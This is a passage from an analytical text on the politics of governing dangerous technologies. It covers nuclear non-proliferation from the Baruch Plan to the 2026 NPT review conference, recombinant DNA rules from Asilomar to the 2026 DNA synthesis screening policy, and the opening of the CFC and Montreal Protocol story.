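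For the Soviet Union, joining meant letting foreigners into a closed country to map its uranium and laboratories, which would also reveal targets for bombers. The Authority would answer to a United Nations in which the United States had most of the votes. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow had only "two cards", its scientific progress and its uranium, both unknown to Washington. The Americans wanted information about both before deciding whether to continue.

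The order of the steps would have been a serious obstacle even between friendlier states. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these disclosures would do the Soviet Union 40 units of harm at the start, and that American disarmament would bring it 100 units of benefit at the end. Joining is worthwhile only if Soviet leaders think the chance that the Americans will finish the process is above 40 per cent. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, which would have put the same kind of risk on the United States. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called for the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

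In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Bad diplomacy is the main rival explanation for the failure. Baruch spent months on the veto, although critics such as Acheson pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war whatever the voting rules. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more skilful negotiators would have succeeded. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal danger to Stalin, who was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so this judgement is less certain for Moscow than for Washington.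 Still, neither side's participation condition was met, and nobody offered a side payment that might have changed this.

In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, proposed that the Soviet Union refrain from building atomic weapons. In return, the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. His proposal included no inspections or penalties, and some of his colleagues thought he wanted to hand over the weapon itself. But the idea of trading civil technology for restraint returned eight years later, aimed at countries that did not yet have a bomb.

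### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had atomic bombs, and other countries were learning the science. That December, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for farming, medicine and electricity. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace. It did not require countries to surrender their mines or weapons to join.

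This eased the terms of membership enough for the rivals to accept them. The United States could win friends and sell reactors, and the Soviet Union could do the same among its own allies. Poorer countries would get research reactors and training. Scientists in many countries gained laboratories that their governments would not otherwise have paid for.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and limit its military use. It never became a major supplier of nuclear fuel, because exporters preferred to deal directly with their customers. An online essay, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, calls the agency much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed, which is true of its powers. Its dual role creates an obvious risk of capture, since the agency that inspects reactors also promotes their spread. The dual role also gives states with no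 interest in policing others a reason to pay their dues.

The United States had to make a separate bargain with companies at home. Congress had opened reactor ownership to private companies in 1954, but they feared that one accident would ruin them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million. A 1957 study for the government estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage. That year, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability at $560 million per accident and had the government cover the $500 million beyond private insurance.

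The cap was a side payment to reactor owners and manufacturers. In the worst case in that study, victims could have recovered about 8 cents for each dollar of property damage. The rest of the cost would have fallen on people who might live near a future reactor and had no reason to organise in 1957. This arrangement was close to what Wilson called client politics. The Act gave victims an assured fund, which a bankrupt company could not have provided, but it also weakened the owners' financial incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Reactor operators later tried to reduce this problem by policing one another's safety.

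### The treaty's bargain

Research reactors and trained physicists also brought more countries closer to a bomb. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It distinguishes states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all others.

| Party | What it gives | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| The five recognised weapon states (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China) | A promise not to pass on weapons, and to negotiate towards disarmament | Fewer nuclear rivals, while keeping their own weapons for now |
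| Other members | A promise never to acquire weapons, and inspection of their nuclear material | Access to civil technology, the disarmament promise, and some assurance about their neighbours |
| Exporting members | Inspection of what they sell to states without weapons | A market with less risk of arming a customer |

The treaty differs from the ten-state example in the last item of the second row. A country usually has less need for a nuclear bomb if its neighbour doesn't have one, so each new member can make joining more attractive to other countries.

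The superpowers were willing to cooperate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 partly because neither expected to win a nuclear war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of lessons from nuclear history, cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible once the two sides were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. In 1946, the Soviet Union had seen the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty instead preserved the dominance of five states, including the Soviet Union. Hatz notes that critics have long objected to this division between the five and all other states.

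Force and protection also kept states from building bombs. West Germany and Japan relied on American forces for defence. South Korea and Taiwan also depended on the United States for security, and in the 1970s it pressed them to end their work on nuclear weapons. For these states, an offer of reactors may have mattered less than the risk of losing an ally. This is still self-interest, but the benefit came from the alliance, and the treaty mainly recorded the result.

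### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the treaty's form of verification. For a member without nuclear weapons, they work roughly as follows:

1. The government signs an agreement with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material and the places that hold it.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of everything that enters and leaves, much as a bank does with cash, and the government reports the totals.
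3. Inspectors visit to count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples. Between visits, cameras record activity and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.
4. If the stock does not match the books, inspectors ask for an explanation. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and plans its checks around finding a loss of that size in time to react.
5. If the answers don't satisfy the agency, its Board of Governors can refer the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

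Thirteen of the Board's 35 members hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). This gives extra weight to the states best able to wreck the system. The body that inspects for chemical weapons later copied the design.

Accounting becomes harder in large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error. Problems like this had led Oppenheimer's group to prefer ownership.

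Accounts of nuclear material also don't cover undeclared plants. Iraq was a party to the treaty but ran a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information, access to more sites at short notice, and the right to swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. States can choose whether to accept it.

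Iran's nuclear program tested both the detection and the punishment of violations. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret work in 2002, and inspectors then found that the country had broken its obligations. The Security Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted tight limits and extensive inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept complying at first, then complied less as the sanctions grew heavier. That sequence fits the compliance condition well, because Iran had much less reason to comply once the reward was gone.

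### The exporters' race

The treaty requires inspection of exported nuclear material and equipment, but it leaves exporters plenty of room to compete by offering looser terms. Suppose two exporters bid for a reactor contract worth 100 in profit. If both insist on strict terms, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50 on average. A sale on loose terms does 30 worth of harm to each exporter, because the buyer may end up with a bomb. An exporter that loosens its terms alone wins the contract and nets 70, while its competitor loses 30. If both loosen their terms, their chances are even again and each nets 20 on average. Each exporter does better by loosening whatever the other does, so both end up with 20 when they could have had 50.

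West Germany won a deal with Brazil in 1975 for up to eight reactors by including enrichment and reprocessing technology, which American companies could not offer. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, to South Korea and Pakistan, but dropped both sales later in the decade under American pressure.

Loose supply terms had already helped India build a nuclear device. In May 1974 it exploded one made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Canada had obtained a promise of peaceful use but no right to IAEA inspections, and India described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India had never joined it.

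The main exporters began meeting in London the following year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The seven founders included the United States and the Soviet Union, as well as France, which had not signed the treaty. Their guidelines, published in 1978, listed items that members would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections, and urged restraint over enrichment and reprocessing. In 1992 the group agreed that any customer the treaty did not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state must put all its nuclear activities under safeguards, including facilities it had built itself.

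The guidelines are not legally binding, but each exporter is better off if all of them follow the rules than if none do. The exporters make decisions by consensus, so a single member can block a change. The guidelines also protect companies that already sell enriched fuel from new competitors, and a cartel of sellers would probably have defended some of the same rules. Developing countries complained that the exporters were withholding technology that the treaty had promised them.

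### The exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group made its largest exception for India, the country it was first aimed at. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civil nuclear trade, and Congress changed American law the following year. On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement to place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. India promised to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and to continue its voluntary pause in nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and the other eight reactors without inspection, and did not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

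The American government wanted India as a partner against China's growing power. Reactor makers in the United States, France and Russia expected large orders. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter conditions before giving way under heavy American pressure. Any one of them could have blocked the exemption under the consensus rule, but none had enough at stake to keep resisting.

The exemption weakened a club benefit, because trade in civil nuclear technology had been one of the rewards for giving up weapons, and India now received much of it while keeping its weapons. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, despite objections that the group's rules did not allow it. Supporters of the exemption could reply that international inspectors could now inspect more of India's reactors and that India was never going to disarm.

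The strategic partnership was probably a stronger reason for the exemption than commercial interest. In 2010 India's parliament passed a law that lets reactor operators seek damages from suppliers after an accident, which exposed manufacturers to the kind of risk that American law had removed in 1957. American companies did not get the contracts they had expected and lobbied for, and more than a decade after the exemption they had still not built a reactor in India, but the partnership survived.

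### Does civil help spread the bomb?

Exchanging nuclear technology for restraint makes sense only if the technology does not lead to more bombs than the restraint prevents. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that civil nuclear help does spread weapons. He analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received help were statistically more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

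Fuhrmann argues that civil nuclear help makes a bomb cheaper and gives a government experts who can build it, so the option already exists when a threat appears. He supported this with case studies of India and South Africa. The correlation could also arise if governments that already wanted a bomb sought civil help. Signed agreements are also only a rough measure of the help that was delivered.

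Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. He accepted that such programmes increase technical capacity but argued that they also have political effects that make proliferation less likely. Foreign governments watch a country with power reactors closely, so a secret weapons effort is more likely to be discovered. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because it often depends on imported fuel and parts.

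A simple count partly supports Miller. About thirty countries run power reactors and nine have nuclear weapons. Two of the nine, Israel and North Korea, have never had a commercial nuclear power industry, and several others, including the United States and China, built their first bombs before they had one. But most countries with reactors are rich or have powerful allies, which gives them other reasons not to want a bomb. Pakistan fits Miller's argument less well, since its leaders decided to seek a weapon in 1972, just as their first power reactor was coming into service.

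The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann counted agreements to provide nuclear help and Miller studied nuclear energy programmes. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor, which supplied no electricity. The safest inducement would then be a power station that runs on imported fuel, because the supplier can cut off the fuel if the owner cheats. Help with research reactors, reprocessing and training, of which Atoms for Peace offered a great deal, is riskier because a government keeps most of what it has learned when relations break down.

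### After the 2026 review conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, held in New York in April and May, ended without agreement on a final document, as did the conferences of 2015 and 2022. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

The immediate dispute was over Iran. The final draft stated that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping the reference and Iran refused it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the members. Chatham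 House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that a smaller agreement on improving the review process also failed when Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that all three failures were over a single regional issue, and thinks the conferences should not focus on such issues. But deeper disagreements lay behind the 2026 failure. Negotiators had already dropped references to no first use of nuclear weapons and to a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). New START expired in February 2026. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to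 a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Disarmament was always the hardest part of the bargain to enforce. The treaty obliges the weapon states to negotiate but sets no dates, and other members have no good way to punish them. *A Broken Bargain*, an analysis by the British disarmament think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked duties as separate. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the weapon states that they could not assume others would keep their promises if they neglected their own.

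The attacks on Iran raise a different problem for the participation condition. The IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties, so other members may see the attacks as punishment for cheating. But a government deciding how much to show inspectors could conclude that openness had not protected Iran's plants. Soviet officials had similar fears in 1946.

None of this has yet broken up the regime. The treaty has 191 parties and its obligations remain in force. European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* points out that most states without nuclear weapons were prepared to accept a final text that largely watered down their priorities, especially on disarmament. This suggests they still think they are better off inside the treaty. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with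 preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nobody can test that number, and alliances deserve part of the credit, but the actual total of nine is far below what many people feared in the 1960s.

In November 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over all three parts of the original exchange: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The next review conference is due in 2031. Any member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. No other state had left by the 2026 conference.

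## Genetic engineering: from the Asilomar meeting to DNA order screening

The biologists who worried about genetic engineering in 1974 were almost the only people who could do it, whereas the physicists who wanted to control the bomb in 1946 had little left to withhold. The biologists proposed restrictions before any government did, helped write the rules, and then helped persuade Congress not to replace them with a law. The federal government enforced those rules by threatening to withdraw research grants, and in November 2026 it chose the same penalty to control purchases of synthetic DNA.

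Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA cut from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies it each time it divides, and may also make the protein the DNA codes for, such as human insulin.

### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that an escaped bacterium might spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much simpler way to move genes into bacteria, which many other laboratories could soon copy.

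Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT in April 1974. Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* that July. They asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments they considered most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The group also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines.

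Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Olson's theory would predict some free riders, since no law or penalty enforced the request. But few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and anyone who published a result from them would have revealed that they had broken the pause. The pause also lasted only about seven months and stopped everyone at once, so nobody fell behind a competitor.

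Conscience probably mattered too. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, although they had as much to gain as anyone from continuing the research. They also had commercial prospects to protect. Stanford applied for a patent on their method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early gene-cloning experiment alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs.

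### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

About 150 people met on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were American scientists, but companies and government agencies also sent representatives, and 16 journalists attended (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). Nobody had good data on the hazards, and several prominent scientists thought any restrictions would be a mistake.

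The organisers had also invited a few lawyers and other outsiders. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of them recalls that his job was to make the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. For scientists who disliked guidelines, this meant that the likely alternative was lawsuits and rules written by somebody else, rather than complete freedom.

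The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if the safety measures matched the estimated risk, but they wanted scientists to put off a few experiments altogether. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes two kinds of barrier. Physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological barriers are weakened bacteria that would die if they got out.

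NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. There were four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Limited access, and more care with procedures that create droplets |
| P3 | Air that flows inward, and safety cabinets for handling organisms |
| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets, and a shower on the way out |

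A second scale, from EK1 to EK3, covered the bacteria. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, tests had to show that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 added tests in animals or people. The two scales were used together, so a scientist who wanted to clone random pieces of monkey DNA could use either EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory or the less thoroughly tested EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory.

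Universities had to set up committees to review the work, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose NIH funding. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval. The grants worked as a club benefit because most academic biologists depended on them and could get them only by following the guidelines. But NIH had no grants to withhold from a company that paid for its own research.

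The arrangement favored scientists. An advisory committee made up mostly of scientists decided which precautions each experiment needed. NIH ran the system, but it also funded the research and wanted it to succeed, much as the IAEA both inspected and promoted nuclear power. NIH could also loosen the guidelines without asking Congress. This created a real risk of capture, although in 1976 few people outside the field understood the experiments well enough to judge them.

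### Why Congress passed no law

The first serious challenge came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. In July 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later set up a review board of residents who were not biologists. The board decided the work could go ahead with a few precautions beyond NIH's, and the council made these law in February 1977. Other towns and states began to consider rules of their own.

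Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, the most threatening to scientists, would have created a national commission with a majority of non-scientists to license and inspect laboratories. Representative Paul Rogers proposed a milder bill that would have left the health department in charge. Both bills would have extended federal rules to private companies. Friends of the Earth and some other environmental groups wanted strict controls.

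The American Society for Microbiology led the lobbying against the Kennedy bill, with help from several universities. Its leaders could accept a limited law if it stopped towns and states from writing stricter rules. Other biologists attacked the case for legislation. In June 1977, specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Cohen also reported evidence that some of the feared genetic combinations could arise naturally.

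Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn, and neither chamber passed a bill. In Wilson's terms, this was entrepreneurial politics, with Kennedy as the entrepreneur. The public had a small and uncertain interest in preventing an accident that had never happened. The scientists, who supplied most of the expert testimony, would have lost time and independence immediately under regulation.

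The rules still did not apply to companies, but the main companies said they would follow them. Doing so was much less of a burden than a licensing law would have been, and a company that had followed the national standard would have a better defence if an accident led to a lawsuit. Companies were more worried about trade secrets, so in 1980 NIH let them submit their plans voluntarily and in confidence. It had also begun to grant exceptions to its restriction on cultures larger than 10 litres. Without exceptions, it would have been impossible to manufacture insulin. NIH did not inspect company laboratories as a regulator would, so most of the evidence that companies complied comes from the companies themselves.

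NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and again over the next few years. By 1982 most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt. New evidence supported these changes. In one set of experiments, scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious than the virus itself. But scientists and companies would have wanted weaker rules anyway, so the relaxation alone doesn't show whether the evidence or their interests mattered more.

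In Britain, trade union representatives sat on the advisory committee and wanted to protect laboratory workers. British controls also became looser after 1978, partly because of worries about foreign competition, which suggests that commercial pressure helped relax the rules even where people exposed to the risk had a say. But American scientists didn't get everything they wanted. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary for everyone, and grant recipients remained bound by them.

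### What the organisers left out

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a success for self-government. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes the usual story, in which scientists secured both public trust and the benefits of their research by governing themselves. The record offers some support for this. The scientists spoke up before anyone had been hurt, delayed their own work and invited reporters to watch their debates. No known epidemic has come from a recombinant organism that escaped a laboratory.

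The historian Susan Wright sees the Asilomar meeting as a political event. Her book *Molecular Politics* covers the struggle among interest groups for control of genetic engineering in the United States and Britain. In an email reproduced in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, Wright argues that the organisers designed the meeting to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and so had to keep future military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda.

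According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers of the Asilomar meeting knew that many participants were worried about biological warfare but thought that discussing it would cause alarm. They justified leaving it out by citing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty and sent three respected scientists to Asilomar, but was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA. The convention had no inspectors to discover this, and the drug industry later resisted proposals to add them.

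Even people who took part in the 1975 meeting accept much of Wright's account of its agenda. Twenty-five years later, many of the original leaders returned to Asilomar with historians, ethicists and officials. The Genetic Literacy Project reports a consensus there that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organisers limited it to questions of safety.

The two views disagree mainly about whether it was reasonable to leave out broader questions in order to reach an agreement. Molecular biologists could answer a question about airlocks, and nearly all of them could accept the answer. They probably could not have agreed in four days about patents, weapons or changing human embryos. But leaving those questions out also protected the scientists' control, because they had no better claim than anyone else to decide about patents and weapons. The people who would have cared most about the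 omitted questions were mostly absent, so the agreement did not need their consent.

Self-interest therefore explains who controlled the rules, and why the rules never became law, better than it explains the pause. A group acting only to protect itself could have kept quiet in 1974. Berg's colleagues instead publicized risks that few politicians had heard of, and some of these scientists regretted it when Congress took an interest.

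### Screening orders for DNA

By the 2000s a laboratory could send a genetic sequence to a company, which would make the DNA and mail it back, so the laboratory no longer had to cut genes out of an organism. In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the service could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups took the first steps to prevent misuse and developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought part of the smallpox genome by mail, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

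An order tells the company both what the customer wants and who the customer is, as IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out. Screening uses both:

1. Software compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, the company checks the customer, the institution and the intended use.
3. The company then fills the order or refuses it, and may report a suspicious one to the authorities.

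A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match doesn't automatically mean a refusal. Investigating a match takes skilled staff and can delay the order.

In 2009 several manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders under a common protocol. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the American DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A provider that skips screening may win the sale. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, call this a collective action problem, because competitors that don't screen can offer lower prices and faster delivery.

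A comparison with invented figures shows why a company might ask for regulation. Two companies each fill 100,000 orders a year at $100 each. Each order costs $90 to make, and screening it would add $4.

| Situation | Profit of company A | Profit of company B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company screens | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only A screens; B cuts its price to $98 and takes 30,000 of A's orders | $420,000 | $1,040,000 |
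| The law makes both screen, and the price rises to $103 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Company A would earn the most if nobody screened, but it may have decided to screen anyway, because it believes in screening or because one attack with its DNA could destroy the business. If it screens, A earns $480,000 more a year when the law makes B screen too. B loses only $140,000, so A has more reason to lobby for the rule than B has to lobby against it. Customers pay an extra $860,000 in total, an average of $4.30 an order, and few of them will organise over that amount.

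Unlike the Sunday bootleggers, the consortium's members profit when competitors comply. But a rule could still favour large companies too much. If screening required $200,000 a year in staff and software regardless of sales, it would add $2 per order for a provider with 100,000 orders a year but $40 for one with 5,000, which could put the smaller provider out of business. Free software reduces this danger. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) report that Tessa Alexanian spent several years building an open-source screening tool and getting companies around the world to adopt it. They hope that more than 80 per cent of providers will screen both orders and customers by 2030.

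### From guidance to a funding condition

The US health department published its first screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. Both versions were voluntary. In October 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to make screening a condition of federal research funding. The resulting framework, published on 29 April 2024, required recipients of life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from providers that followed its rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Providers mostly had to attest to their own compliance.

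In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the framework. That July, in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the campaign group ARI urged Congress to write the funding condition into law. It feared that abrupt changes between administrations would weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening.

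The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main changes:

- **Suppliers.** Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
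- **Testing.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening systems, so that regulators rely less on companies' own word.
- **Penalties.** A violation can end a recipient's funding immediately and bar it from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

Scientists generally welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, reports that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work it must do before the rules take full effect in October 2027. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers, but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

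Companies that sell to federally funded laboratories may well screen every customer, because running two systems would be a nuisance. But NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to take on the cost. The 1976 guidelines also did not bind privately funded companies, but those companies could volunteer to follow them without losing sales to others that did not. A DNA maker that screens risks losing sales in this way with every order. A future president could also revise the new policy, as Trump did with the last one.

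### Who wants a binding law

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to cover the whole American market. It would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would allow fines of up to $750,000 for organisations, according to the bill text quoted in Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a blog post hostile to the bill. A bipartisan House bill followed on 31 August.

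That June an unusually broad group asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Their open letter appears in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa, the chair of the gene synthesis consortium, and many biologists and security experts. They wrote that people can support screening whatever their view of AI, but argued that AI progress makes screening more urgent.

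The signatories gave public-spirited reasons, but most of them also had something to gain:

| Group | Probable stake in a binding law |
|---|---|
| DNA makers that already screen | Competitors could no longer save money by skipping it |
| AI companies | Less risk of a disaster blamed on their models, at little cost to themselves |
| Companies that sell screening services | More customers |
| Biologists | Less risk of a disaster that brings harsher rules, though they would pay slightly more for DNA |
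| Biosecurity groups | Success for a policy they have promoted for years |

The companies that sell screening resemble the maker of recorders in the neutron-source example, because they earn money from compliance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding this industry in the United States, which would also give the rules a permanent lobby. The paper lists regulatory capture among the risks. The letter's supporters also asked for a consistent national standard instead of differing state laws, much as the microbiologists did in 1977. But the microbiologists mainly wanted to protect their own freedom, while these companies want the government to police their competitors.

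Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress. The delay is hard to explain with a theory based on interests, since most of the organised groups that spoke up supported the rule and no powerful opponent was visible. One explanation is that nobody important would lose much if Congress did nothing for another year. Screening also has few full-time advocates. IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who worked only on the security of DNA synthesis.

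Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for providers in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, which needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign companies had to screen orders to sell in the United States. Access to the American market would then be the club benefit, which would matter most to companies with many American customers and little to those that sold only in their own countries.

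## Ozone-depleting chemicals: DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

In 1986 DuPont, an American chemical company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, backed international limits on them. It went further than the DNA makers that want a screening law, who would go on selling the same product under that law. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and its 198 parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

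CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap, nontoxic and hard to burn, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and fluids for cleaning electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

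### DuPont's first defence

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's interest through the dispute over CFCs. In the mid-1970s the company had more than half of American capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results of industry-funded research. A spokesman warned that businesses connected to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

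Consumers began turning away from CFC sprays before the US government restricted them. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. European governments refused to do the same, so producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept their aerosol customers.

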